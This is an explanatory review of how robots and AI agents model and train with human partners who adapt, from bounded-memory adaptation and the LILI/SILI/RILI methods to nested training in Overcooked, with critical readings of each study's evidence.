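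The results on human listeners may be more useful for building simulated partners. Okumura and colleagues estimated how closely each person's decisions followed the rule. On average, people accepted about 20 per cent of the names that a listener following the rule would almost never accept, and 85 per cent of those such a listener would always accept. Individuals varied a good deal. The published CHAI simulations don't include estimates for individual people, which a developer could use to create simulated listeners that differ from one another realistically.

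The rule also takes much less computation than CHAI, because each decision needs only one ratio and no list of lexicons. But it has no penalty for long messages and no separate memory for each partner, so a program using only this rule would not shorten its descriptions or return to long ones with a new partner.

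## Which simpler models of an adapting person have agents planned with or trained on?

Robotics researchers have for years used models of adapting partners, much simpler than CHAI, to plan robots' actions and to train robots. Their tasks mostly involve moving things rather than naming them, so a convention might be which way to turn a table or which lane to pass in. The models fall into three families. The first describes a person who may switch to the robot's way of doing the task after a disagreement. The second describes a partner with a hidden strategy that changes between rounds. The third describes a person who is still learning how the robot moves.

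### A person who may switch after a disagreement

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensors point forwards, so it should face the door, but the person doesn't know this and starts turning the table the other way. If they keep turning in opposite directions, the table stays where it is.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes the person in this task with the bounded-memory adaptation model, first published in 2016. When the person and the robot are following different ways of doing the task, the person switches to the robot's way with probability α. This α is the person's adaptability and is unrelated to αₛ and αₗ in CHAI. It ranges from 0, for a person who never switches, to 1, for a person who switches after a single disagreement.

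In this bounded-memory model, the person judges what the robot is doing from its last k moves, which may be ambiguous. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles, and the arm may override the joystick. If the arm moves straight ahead, it could be going for either bottle. The chance that the person switches to the other bottle is their adaptability, α, multiplied by the probability they assign to the arm heading for that bottle. For someone with an adaptability of 0.75, an ambiguous move gives a 38 per cent chance of switching, and an unmistakable one gives 75 per cent. The researchers set k to 1 because most people who changed their minds did so in reaction to the arm's previous move.

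### How the robot estimates adaptability

The robot can't observe α directly, so its program starts with a probability for each of five possible values and revises them after every disagreement. The program uses a Bayesian update, as CHAI does. It multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α if the person insists and by α if the person switches. The table shows these updates for a robot that starts with equal probabilities for all five values, assuming that both sides' aims are obvious.

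| What the person has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Insisted once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Insisted twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Insisted three times | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Switched at the first disagreement | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

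With a joystick, the person's intended bottle is also uncertain, because people overshoot or push the wrong way. The program therefore keeps a probability for each combination of adaptability and intended bottle. It plans with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when some facts, such as the arm's position, are visible and others must be estimated.

The plan weighs the better outcome against the penalty for disagreeing. In the bottle task, the better bottle earns 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement loses 0.32. A person with adaptability α switches after an average of 1/α disagreements, so holding out loses about 0.32/α points. This is less than the extra point if α is above roughly a third. With a more stubborn person, the robot should give way unless it is close enough to its own bottle to get there before the penalties add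 up to a point. Simulated users with an adaptability of 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle because they moved straight ahead at first, and the arm was nearly there by the time the program inferred that they were stubborn.

Carrying a table needs no separate penalty for disagreement, because a disagreement stops all progress. The two ways of carrying the table earn 20 and 15 points, and the program discounts a reward by 10 per cent for every step of delay. The better way is worth 16.2 points after two stalled steps and 14.6 after three, which is less than the 15 points the robot would have earned by giving in at once.

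### What happened when people met this robot

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the bottle task with 51 people. Each person chose which bottle the arm should fetch first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better one. Everyone played three rounds. One group's robot planned with the adaptation model, another's always followed the person's preference, and the third's always went for the better bottle.

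Of the 16 people whose robot used the adaptation model, 12 steered towards the other bottle in at least one round and 9 did so in the final round. Of the 17 whose robot followed them, 15 kept their first choice throughout, so the robot's behaviour probably caused most of the switches. People with the adaptation-model robot rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than people whose robot ignored them. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people whose robot always followed them, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust.

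The model also has no rule for what people carry over from one round to the next. It covers switches towards the robot's way during a round, but three people who went along with the robot at some point had returned to their own bottle by the final round. The setting may have made people unusually flexible, because the two bottles stood in symmetrical positions and nobody had much reason to care which came first. People might hold on longer to a preference that mattered to them.

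The table-carrying study tested whether speech helps. Participants watched videos of the robot online and clicked buttons to turn the table. The researchers first estimated each person's adaptability by dividing the number of times they switched by the number of disagreements. They used the distribution of these estimates as the robot's starting probabilities. The estimates are rough because a person may switch only once or twice. Someone with a true adaptability of 0.5 has an even chance of switching at the first disagreement and looking like someone with an adaptability of 1.

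In the main experiment, 151 people worked with one of three versions of the robot. The silent version could only act, and 60 per cent of its partners adopted its way of turning the table. The second could also give instructions, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and all of its partners adopted its way. The third could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and 79 per cent of its partners switched, which was not significantly more than with the silent robot. Some participants doubted that it knew best. Nikolaidis and colleagues then dropped "I think" from the sentence and tested it on 52 more people. Of these, 90 per cent switched, which was not significantly different from the result with the original wording.

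The researchers gave each simulated person a second number, the probability of following a spoken request. A person's adaptability could also change when the robot claimed to know best. Otherwise it stayed fixed throughout the task, so a person who had followed the robot's way for ten rounds would abandon it as readily as someone who had just adopted it.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) presents a related model in which a person chooses the best response to the robot's last action, based on their own beliefs about the rewards. After seeing the outcome, the person learns the true reward with some probability. A robot that plans with this model may fail on purpose if the failure would teach the person something useful.

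### Hidden strategies that change between rounds

The switching model needs a list of the possible ways to do the task, which a developer may not have. Researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech instead let the agent work out for itself what distinguishes one partner strategy from another. The partner has a strategy z that stays the same during a round and changes afterwards:

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f( · | zᵢ, hᵢ)

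Here i is the round number, hᵢ is the agent's record of that round, and f is the partner's learning rule. The sign ~ means that the next strategy is drawn from the probabilities given by f, so it may be partly random. The agent never sees z or f, only the record of its own situations, actions and rewards.

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, introduced a training method for this setting called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). It has three parts, which train together:

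1. **An encoder.** This neural network turns the record of the last round into a short list of numbers, which serves as a prediction of the partner's next strategy.
2. **A decoder.** A second network uses the list to predict how the agent's actions in the next round will turn out and what they will earn. When its predictions are wrong, training adjusts both networks, so the list comes to contain whatever about the partner affects the agent.
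3. **A policy.** The agent chooses its actions using both the current situation and the list. Training rewards it for what it earns over all future rounds, not only the current one.

Long-term reward leads the agent to influence its partner, even though nobody tells it to. A sacrifice in this round is worthwhile if it brings a more convenient partner strategy in the next.

In one simulation, the agent has to get close to an invisible target on a circle. If the agent ends a round inside the circle, the target moves a little clockwise, and if it ends outside, the target moves counterclockwise. A version of LILI trained to maximise only the current round's reward follows the target. The full version stops just inside or just outside the circle to keep the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point. It earned more reward than the single-round version and almost as much as an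 agent that could see the target.

Xie and colleagues also trained a robot arm to block air hockey shots from another robot, which always aimed away from where the arm had last blocked. By the end of training, LILI blocked 91 per cent of shots, compared with 44 per cent for a standard reinforcement-learning method that did not represent its opponent's strategy. Blocks on the left earned a bonus, and LILI got its opponent to shoot left 41 per cent of the time. The most it could have achieved was about half, because the opponent changed its aim after every block.

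Only one person, an expert player, took part in the human test. The player took 40 shots at each of two trained robots, also aiming away from where the robot had last blocked. The greedy version of LILI stopped 29 shots, and the standard method stopped 18. The researchers didn't test the full version this way because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed against a person's less precise shots. They had planned a study with ten or more people, but the pandemic limited their access to the laboratory. The experiment shows that a robot can anticipate a person who follows a known rule, but it didn't test whether LILI can influence people.

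### A reward for keeping the partner stable

Learning how a partner changes can take an agent a long time. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, suggest that it may be easier to stop the partner from changing. Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), adds a penalty to LILI:

total reward = (1 − v) × task reward − v × d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁)

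The distance d measures how much the partner's predicted strategy has changed since the previous round, and the weight v sets how much that change counts. When the method sorts strategies into a fixed number of types, d is 0 if the type stays the same and 1 if it changes. The agent optimizes only for the task when v is 0 and only for keeping its partner predictable when v is 1.

One of the seven simulated tasks is close to a reference game. A speaker knows which landmark the agent should go to and sends a signal for it, but the agent doesn't know the speaker's code. If the agent passes near the speaker, the speaker keeps the same code for the next round. Otherwise it picks a new one at random. After about 250 rounds, SILI learned to detour past the speaker, which kept the code fixed so that it could learn what the signals meant. LILI made the detour briefly after about 1,250 rounds but abandoned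 it because it lowered reward in the short run. SILI also did better than an agent that could see the current code, since that agent still had to learn what each of many codes meant. In this task, however, SILI received direct information about when the code had changed.

The method depends on the agent being able to do something that keeps the partner's strategy the same, and that stable strategy should be at least as good for the agent as the others. If it is worse, the extra reward may lead the agent to prefer a predictable partner to a more useful one. Wang and colleagues tested SILI only in simulation and did not establish how a robot could get people to keep to one strategy.

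Researchers wrote the simulated partners' learning rules by hand, and most fit into a sentence:

| Task | What the partner does in the next round | What a trained agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Air hockey, LILI | Aims away from the last block | Make the partner alternate between left and middle |
| Driving, SILI | Merges right if the agent moved left early enough, and otherwise takes the lane the agent last used | Always pass early on the left |
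| Reaching for a dish, SILI | Keeps its goal if the robot ended with its arm raised, and otherwise picks another | Raise its arm at the end of every round |
| Speaker and listener, SILI | Keeps its code if the agent came close | Make a detour past the speaker |

The partner in the driving task comes closest to forming a convention. Once it expects the agent to pass on the left, it moves right, and both can keep doing this indefinitely. But this convention is written into the partner's code, so the agent only has to discover it, whereas two people could have settled on either side. In extra simulations, Xie and colleagues made some partners' rules noisy or dependent on several past rounds, and LILI still worked when given reasonably long histories.

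### Partners with different learning rules

People don't all react to a robot in the same way, but LILI and SILI each assume a single learning rule. *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) trains an agent with several partners whose learning rules differ. Its encoder uses several past rounds, four in the simulations, because one round may not be enough to tell two rules apart. For example, if a target moves clockwise after the agent ends inside a circle, it may be reacting to the agent, or it may always move clockwise. To tell which, the agent has to see how the target moves after the agent ends outside the circle.

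The training partners swapped at random, with a 1 per cent chance after each round, and the agent was never told. In each of the three simulated tasks, one partner ignored the agent and moved on to its next position, lane or goal, so the agent also had to learn when it couldn't influence its partner. This partner is fixed as defined earlier, even though its strategy varies. Averaged over the three partners, RILI outperformed LILI and SILI in all three tasks.

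A version called RILI-Transfer adapts to a new partner by updating only its encoder and decoder, keeping its trained policy fixed. Before each round, it takes 10 to 80 varied examples of its earlier behaviour, predicts the reward each would get with this partner, and repeats the one with the highest prediction. In simulations over 500 rounds, it adapted faster than an agent trained from scratch or one that retrained all its networks. Because it can only repeat earlier behaviour, it may fail with a partner who requires something quite different.

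Parekh and colleagues then recruited 18 people to build towers from four coloured blocks. In each of 35 rounds, a robot arm pushed the blocks different distances across a table and the person stacked them. The robot earned the most when the tower matched a particular order, which the participants never learned. For instance, if a person puts the nearest block at the top, the robot has to push the intended top block closest. RILI-Transfer's rewards settled higher than SILI's with all three kinds of builder, including one absent from its training. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

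This is better evidence than results from a single air hockey player, but we can learn little from it about people who adapt. The researchers expected everybody to build from the bottom up, so they assigned each participant one of three building rules. The robot had to discover which rule each person was using, but a person who followed instructions would build the same tower from the same layout in round 35 as in round one. By the definitions used here, such a person behaves like a fixed partner who responds to the layout.

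The result is also less certain than the reported statistics imply. The test has 88 degrees of freedom, so it probably counted the last five rounds of all 18 people as 90 separate observations. Rounds played by the same person tend to be alike, so these 90 observations carry less information than 90 independent ones would.

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), a longer version of this work, includes a study that gave people more freedom. Each person chose how to avoid the robot in a virtual game of tag, and RILI learned from scratch how to catch them. In another study, a robot arm that had practised with simulated partners tried to match people's towers over 30 rounds. Parekh and Losey report higher rewards than with earlier methods in both studies. They also derive a lower limit on RILI's expected average performance with new partners, but it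 holds only if those partners come from the same population as the ones used to measure its performance.

### A person who is learning how the robot moves

A person's behaviour may change simply because they are getting better at the task. Someone who controls a robot arm for the first time might expect it to stop at once, then notice that it drifts and begin to correct for this. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, represent what the person currently believes about the robot as a list of numbers, θ. It may describe how strongly the arm responds to a command, for example, or how far it pulls to one side. Each new observation changes θ:

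θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, x₀, …, xₜ₊₁, u₀, …, uₜ)

The person starts with belief θ₀, x is the robot's position and anything else that matters, and u is the person's command. The index t counts time steps, so the belief can change many times within a round, unlike a hidden strategy in LILI. Tian and colleagues use a neural network to learn f from data rather than writing it as a Bayesian update, because people may not learn in a Bayesian way.

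Nobody can record θ directly, but we can infer it from a person's commands. Suppose someone wants to move an arm 10 centimetres and thinks it moves one centimetre for each unit of command. They give a command of 10, and the arm moves only 4 centimetres. If they then give a command of 16 for the next 10 centimetres, they seem to believe that one unit moves the arm about 0.63 centimetres. This estimate is closer to the true value of 0.4, which would call for a command of 25.

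The fitting procedure applies this idea to whole recordings. It searches for the starting belief and learning rule that make people's actual commands most probable, assuming that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs at the time. Finding the best command for every possible belief would normally take far too much computation, so the researchers make two simplifying assumptions. The next position is a linear function of the current position and command, and the person tries to minimize a penalty that grows with the square of effort and of distance from the goal. A standard formula then gives the best command for any θ.

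Once the robot has a rule for how the person learns, it can plan over the person's beliefs as well as its own position. It executes a mixture of the person's command and its own, and the person learns from what happens. In the teaching experiments, the robot loses reward for the gap between θ and the truth and for changing the person's commands. It therefore intervenes when doing so is likely to teach the person, and should stop when they no longer need help.

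Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners, whose beliefs they could check. One type adjusted its beliefs a little after every observation, while another ignored small surprises. With 50 recordings per task, the network recovered the learners' beliefs increasingly well, and a robot that planned with it corrected them faster than practice alone did. In the arm task, the robot never stopped correcting the learner that ignored small surprises, because the learner didn't notice the small error that remained.

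Modeling how a person learns can also change how a robot assists them. In another simulation, a simulated person tried to put an object into one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed pushed too weakly to change it and eventually gave in. A robot that planned with the learned model pushed harder at the start, and the person changed their mind and needed less help later.

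For the experiment with people, 12 participants supplied recordings for fitting the model and 10 others tested the robot. They guided an arm around four points in a diamond by moving their fingers in front of a webcam. Software made the arm pull to one side, and each person practised both with a robot that taught them and with one that left them alone. The arm pulled in a different direction in each condition, and participants practised with the normal arm in between to carry over less of what they had learned.

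People gave commands closer to the best possible ones when the robot was teaching (p = 0.001). The robot taught by exaggerating the pull at first, which made it easier to notice. The researchers couldn't observe people's beliefs, so they inferred learning from the quality of the commands, which they measured during the teaching sessions. The main result therefore doesn't show how well people would control the arm after the robot stopped intervening.

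The people who supplied the recordings learned without help, but the robot used a learning rule fitted to them to predict people whose commands it was changing. The second group might learn differently if they suspect that the robot is interfering. The improvement shows that the fitted rule was good enough to be useful in this task, but a simulated partner built from it could still respond unrealistically to an agent that helps in a different way.

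### What the three families leave out

None of the published partners in these families keeps expectations about a particular agent separate from expectations about agents in general, so none can reproduce the partial carry-over seen in the tangram experiments. Most also send no messages, so they can't show how messages get shorter. The speaker in Wang and colleagues' simulation sends signals, but it keeps or replaces its whole code at once, whereas people settle on names for some figures sooner than others.

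The table describes the models as researchers have used them. A hidden-strategy learning rule could in principle be far richer than the hand-written ones, but someone would have to write it or fit it to recordings of people.

| | Bounded-memory adaptation | Hidden strategies (LILI, SILI, RILI) | Learned internal picture of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the simulated person remembers | Their current way of doing the task and the robot's last k moves | Usually the current strategy and the last round | A belief about the robot or task, based on everything seen so far |
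| When their behaviour changes | After a disagreement, within a round | Between rounds | At any step |
| What they can learn | To follow the robot's way | To choose the next strategy by a set rule | How the robot moves, or which goal or way of moving is better |
| Data needed | Counts of switches and disagreements for each person | None from people for hand-written rules, but up to thousands of simulated rounds to train the agent | Recordings of people learning the particular task |
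| How agents use the model | Planning, with adaptability estimated during the task | Training, then prediction from recent rounds | Planning over the person's future beliefs |
| Human behaviours it cannot produce | Proposing a new way, returning to an old preference unprompted, or growing more attached to a convention with use | With the published rules, gradual improvement through practice, a change of mind during most tasks' rounds, or a convention that the programmer did not foresee | Guessing what the robot intends, deliberately resisting its help, or negotiating a convention with it |

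## Do agents trained with fixed partners fail when the partner adapts?

Few agents have trained with models like those in the last section. Most train with fixed partners, and simulations suggest that many of them struggle when a partner adapts. In one foraging game, agents that succeeded more than nine times out of ten with fixed partners succeeded only about half the time with adapting ones. This is probably because agents learn to follow fixed partners, and an adapting partner is often trying to follow too.

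### From self-play to varied populations

The easiest training partner to provide for an agent is a copy of itself. In this method, called self-play, the copies practise until they work together smoothly. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that the agent forms a convention with its copy and keeps to it even when a person does something else. Self-play also tends to produce conventions that people don't use.

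Developers can instead record people playing together, train a neural network to predict what a person would do next, and have it play the human's part. But recordings are expensive. Much of this research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and Liang and colleagues assume a developer has only 20 to 50 recorded games. A single network that imitates so few games reproduces only some of the ways people play.

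A third approach is to train with a varied population of partners. Fictitious co-play (distinct from the fictitious-play learning rule) builds this population by training several self-play agents from different random starting points and keeping copies from earlier in their training to stand in for less skilled players. Later methods make the partners more different, for example by training them to do badly with one another so that they settle on incompatible conventions. Partners trained this way can sabotage the game, so newer versions add safeguards.

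Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, trains a generative model on recorded games and draws a new style of partner from it for every round. In a study with 80 people, replacing one population of training partners with generated ones raised the average score from 64 to 88 in the harder of two kitchens. Variety clearly helps, but these are still fixed partners, because nothing the agent does in one round affects the style drawn for the next. The people in the study also played with different agents from game to game, so the scores are weak evidence of what happens when the same two players play together for several rounds.

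### Task rules and partner-specific conventions

An agent with a new partner shouldn't have to learn the whole task again. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates what the rules of a task require from what two partners happen to have settled on. In its simplest game, two players each choose one of four levers and score a point if both choose the same good lever. The rules decide the choice if there is only one good lever, but the players need a convention if there are two.

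Shih and colleagues tested whether people carry such conventions over to a new task. They had 23 pairs play five rounds with three sets of levers. Partners sat in separate rooms and could communicate only by seeing each other's choices after every round. The pairs then played three new sets. One had the same two good levers as an earlier set, and another had a new combination of two good levers. Pairs did much better on their first try with the familiar combination, so they had probably kept their convention.

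The agents in this work use a neural network with a shared part for the task and a separate part for each partner:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · pᵢ(a | z)

πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s with partner i. The task part supplies g and a summary z of the situation, and the partner part supplies pᵢ. Training pushes g towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its training partners. If there is one good lever, every partner uses it, so g puts nearly all its weight there. If half the partners use one good lever and half use another, g splits its weight between them, and pᵢ determines which one the agent uses with partner i.

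When it gets a new partner, the agent keeps the task part and starts a new partner part. It can then concentrate on options that at least some partners use. Agents with this design generally adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives in the lever game, a block-placing game and a small version of the card game Hanabi.

All of these partners were fixed, though. The people in the study worked out their conventions together, while the agents only had to discover conventions that their partners already had. An agent that is good at this may still do badly with a partner who has no convention yet and is waiting for a hint.

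### Why fixed partners produce followers

Suppose an agent trains with three cooks, each of whom always makes a different dish. The agent can't change which dish a cook makes, so it gains nothing by proposing one of its own. It should watch briefly, work out which dish the cook is making and help with that. Waiting loses little time because the cook will start anyway. A participant in Liang and colleagues' study noticed this sort of behaviour when an agent began leaving onions on the counter after the participant had done so.

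Following works badly if the partner does it too. Suppose two players start on different dishes. After a disagreement, one switches to the other's dish with probability a and the other switches with probability b. They agree on the next attempt only if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

| Players | a | b | Chance of agreeing on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
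| Two eager followers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Two stubborn players | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Two undecided players | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A leader and a follower | 0.1 | 0.9 | 82% |

In this simple model, two eager followers do exactly as badly as two stubborn players. If both always switch to the other's last choice, they never agree. Two followers can also fail without switching, if each waits for the other to start until time runs out.

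*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained with fixed partners kept changing recipes when paired with partners that adapted, and did not settle on a stable convention. To solve this, the paper proposes training the agent with partners that already know how to follow.

### Three recipes and three levels of training

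*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in full. It uses a version of Overcooked with three salads: lettuce and onion, tomato and carrot, and potato and broccoli. A counter divides the kitchen, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The players chop their ingredients and put them on a shared plate, then the player on the right delivers it. They have 40 time steps to deliver one salad and can't talk. Each pair plays five rounds, so the players can use what they learned about each other in earlier ones.

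The level-0 partners are three hand-written programs that each make only one salad. They take the shortest path to their own ingredient and ignore what the other player wants.

A level-1 partner is a neural network that trains with all three of these programs. It doesn't know in advance which one it has been paired with. As it plays, it builds up a summary of what it has seen and uses this to choose its next action:

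zₜ = f(hₜ),  aₜ ~ π(a | oₜ, zₜ)

Here hₜ is the record of observations and actions up to time t, zₜ is the summary, oₜ is what the agent can see now, and aₜ is its next action. Training adjusts both f and π to increase the agent's reward. The agent gets no direct information about its partner's type, so the summary has to capture whatever is useful about that type.

The level-2 agent has the same kind of network but trains with ten level-1 partners. Each partner can make any of the salads, and its choice depends on what the agent does, so the agent practices influencing a partner.

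Biswas and colleagues freeze each level before they train the next. A frozen level-1 partner can still adapt, since it keeps using the record of play. If the partner and the agent trained together, they could develop signals that nobody else would understand. With a frozen partner, the agent has to rely on actions the partner already responds to, such as picking up a carrot.

The method is based on the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to estimate both the state of the kitchen and how its partner thinks, including what the partner believes about the agent. Tracking these beliefs exactly would take too much computation, so the method uses the learned summary instead. Biswas and colleagues stop at level 2, partly because psychological research suggests that people reason about each other only to a limited depth. A later section covers a theorem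 on why an agent can't be expected to learn to cooperate with every possible adapting partner.

### What adapting training partners changed

Biswas and colleagues trained six network designs in two ways to find out whether the improvement came from the training partners or the network. Each design practised with the level-0 programs under the original training and with level-1 partners under nested training. They then tested every agent with ten level-1 partners it had not trained with.

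| Design | What it uses to represent the partner | Success, original training | Success, nested training | Commits first, original | Commits first, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | A summary of the series so far | 63% | 82% | 45% | 80% |
| PACE | The same, plus practice in identifying training partners | 56% | 83% | – | – |
| Generalist | A general memory that lasts the whole series | 53% | 87% | 24% | 92% |
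| LIAM | Predictions of what the partner sees and does, with a new memory each round | 50% | 70% | 46% | 73% |
| LIAMX | The same predictions, with a memory that lasts the whole series | 35% | 92% | 23% | 94% |
| LILI | A summary of the previous round | 44% | 68% | 38% | 76% |

All six designs improved, by 19 to 57 percentage points. LIAMX went from the worst result to the best, and NestRL's own design gained least. The choice of training partners therefore seems to matter much more here than any special feature of the network. In partner-by-partner tests, the improvements were significant for four of the designs, but the paper lists no such result for PACE or LILI.

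NestRL's own design scored 63 per cent in a test that in effect paired two followers, because a network trained with level-0 programs is itself a level-1 player. Two followers work together poorly in this kitchen, but they still delivered a salad in well over half the rounds.

The last two columns show how often each agent committed to a recipe before its partner. A player commits when it first picks up an ingredient of the recipe that ends up on the plate. Level-1 partners committed after the level-0 programs in 85.5 per cent of rounds, usually about five steps later. NestRL's level-2 agent committed before its level-1 partner in 79.6 per cent of rounds, by a median of five steps. When it led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84 per cent of the time. The agent learned to lead without being programmed to, because its training partners tended to wait.

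The evidence that leading caused the higher success rates is indirect. When NestRL's agent committed first, the pair succeeded in 88.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 83.1 per cent when its partner committed first, and the difference was not significant. These figures leave out rounds in which no recipe reached the plate. In those rounds, both players might have waited or kept switching, so leading could help mainly by preventing such failures.

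A second game shows more directly whether adaptation is the problem. Two players move around a grid with three types of food, and they can collect an item only by standing next to it and picking it up at the same moment. Each level-0 partner in this game goes for only one type. Biswas and colleagues tested the same agents with these fixed partners and with adapting ones.

| Agent | Success with fixed partners | Success with unseen adapting partners |
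|---|---|---|
| NestRL, nested training | 94% | 86% |
| Generalist, original training | 95% | 58% |
| LILI, original training | 95% | 50% |
| LIAM, original training | 94% | 46% |
| LIAMX, original training | 93% | 38% |

The four agents with original training could clearly collect food, but their success fell by 37 to 55 points when the partner adapted. Some of this drop could be due to unfamiliarity, since they had trained with the fixed partners and never with the adapting ones. But NestRL's agent did well with the fixed partners despite training only with adapting ones.

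The advantage itself seems more reliable than its size, which depends on the details of the experiment. In their earlier abstract, Biswas and colleagues reported success rates of 90 per cent for their method and zero for LIAM, with eight test partners. In the full paper, their method scores lower, and LIAM succeeds half the time even without nested training.

### When the partner can't make every dish

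Leading is easy if the partner can follow any choice the agent makes. Biswas and colleagues also built a larger kitchen with six recipes, where each partner can make only two. The agent doesn't know which two, so it may have to abandon its first choice. NestRL's agent succeeded in 77 per cent of these rounds, and the five other designs in 28 to 41 per cent. Only NestRL had nested training, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the network.

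NestRL's agent seems to test what its partner can do by picking up an ingredient and holding it while the partner reacts. When the ingredient belonged to a recipe the partner could make, the partner took a median of 12 steps to pick up an ingredient it could use, compared with 29 steps when it didn't. After an unsuitable choice, the agent switched to a suitable ingredient 61 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent of the rounds with a switch succeeded.

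Memory may matter more than this testing within a round. The agent's first choice suited the partner in 87 per cent of rounds, whereas guessing would be right a third of the time. An agent that guessed in the first round and chose correctly in the next four would also reach 87 per cent. The agent made an unsuitable choice, switched and then delivered successfully in fewer than 2 per cent of rounds. If the agent does remember its partner from one round to the next, it is using repeated rounds much as a person would.

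An agent built on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better in the three-recipe kitchen than in the six-recipe one. It had not trained with any of the partners. The model chose actions such as picking up a carrot or delivering the plate, and a separate program handled the movement. In the three-recipe kitchen it succeeded in 89 per cent of rounds with adapting partners, compared with 82 per cent for NestRL. In the six-recipe kitchen it succeeded in only 33 per cent, although its success rate rose from 16 per cent in the first round of a series to 46 per cent in the fifth.

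An agent therefore doesn't need to train with adapting partners to do well in the three-recipe kitchen. It may be enough to choose a salad and make it, provided the partner follows. The original-training agents probably had trouble because training with fixed partners had taught them not to do this.

### Why co-training is no easy substitute

Co-training avoids the several stages of nested training by having two adapting agents learn together, and it also gives each agent a partner that changes in response to it. But both agents get more reward whenever they find a habit that works for them, even if it would make no sense to anyone else. For example, one might learn to pause beside the counter when its goal is to get tomatoes, and the other might learn to fetch a carrot when it sees the pause, but a new partner wouldn't know what the pause meant.

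Biswas and colleagues co-trained agents in nine separate runs. Agents succeeded every time with the partners they had trained with, but in only 18.75 per cent of rounds with unseen partners, who appear to have been agents from the other runs. Some of these failures occurred because the agents had settled on different recipes. If the nine agents were split evenly among three recipes, each would share its recipe with two of the other eight, or a quarter of them. However, even agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together, which suggests that they also relied on private signals or details of timing.

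When paired with unseen partners instead of their training partners, nested-trained agents' success fell by 4.9 to 27.7 points, compared with 81.25 points for co-trained agents. However, the two tests were not equally difficult. The nested-trained agents' unseen partners had learned to follow several recipes, whereas the co-trained agents apparently had to work with other co-trained agents, each used to its own partner's habits. Testing both types of agent with the same unseen partners would be fairer. Co-training seems to produce conventions that newcomers can't use, but the difference between these drops probably exaggerates its disadvantage.

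### How much the theorem proves

Biswas and colleagues also offer a proof that nested training keeps agents at every level able to use more than one convention. The proof assumes that the level-0 partners are fixed and follow different, incompatible conventions, and that an agent at each higher level learns a distinct best response to each partner it trains with.

The proof starts at level 1, where an agent that has a distinct best response to each of three incompatible partners can follow three conventions. A level-2 agent trains with partners like this level-1 agent and, by assumption, learns distinct responses to them. According to the proof, it therefore keeps several conventions too, and the same argument applies at each further level.

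The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about distinct responses. At level 1, the assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, because an agent that responds differently to incompatible partners has by definition not settled on one convention. At level 2, it is also doubtful that training would produce such responses. If every level-1 partner can follow the agent to any salad, an agent that always starts with tomatoes can succeed with all of them. Its responses might differ only in timing, and the reward would not encourage it to retain the other two recipes.

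The foraging experiment is better evidence that agents keep several conventions. NestRL's agent succeeded 94 per cent of the time with partners that would each only go for one type of food. An agent that always went for the same type would have succeeded with only about one partner in three. So NestRL's agent had kept its ability to follow a partner, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent.

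### How unfamiliar the unseen partners are

The ten test partners in the three-recipe kitchen were new to the agents, but they learned from the same three level-0 programs as the training partners and differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. Success with them shows that the agent had not simply memorised its training partners, but not that it can handle a partner who learns in some other way.

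Biswas and colleagues tried to make the two sets of partners different by choosing ones that did badly when paired across sets. But we can't tell from low scores between the sets how much the partners differ, because two followers with identical habits may also do badly together, each waiting for the other. The low scores would be good evidence of different conventions if the partners usually took the lead.

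Under nested training, each network design also learned from its own pool of level-1 partners and seems to have been tested with partners of its own kind. LIAMX's 92 per cent and LILI's 68 per cent may therefore partly reflect how easy their partners were to work with. Comparing original and nested training for the same design is more informative than ranking the designs under nested training.

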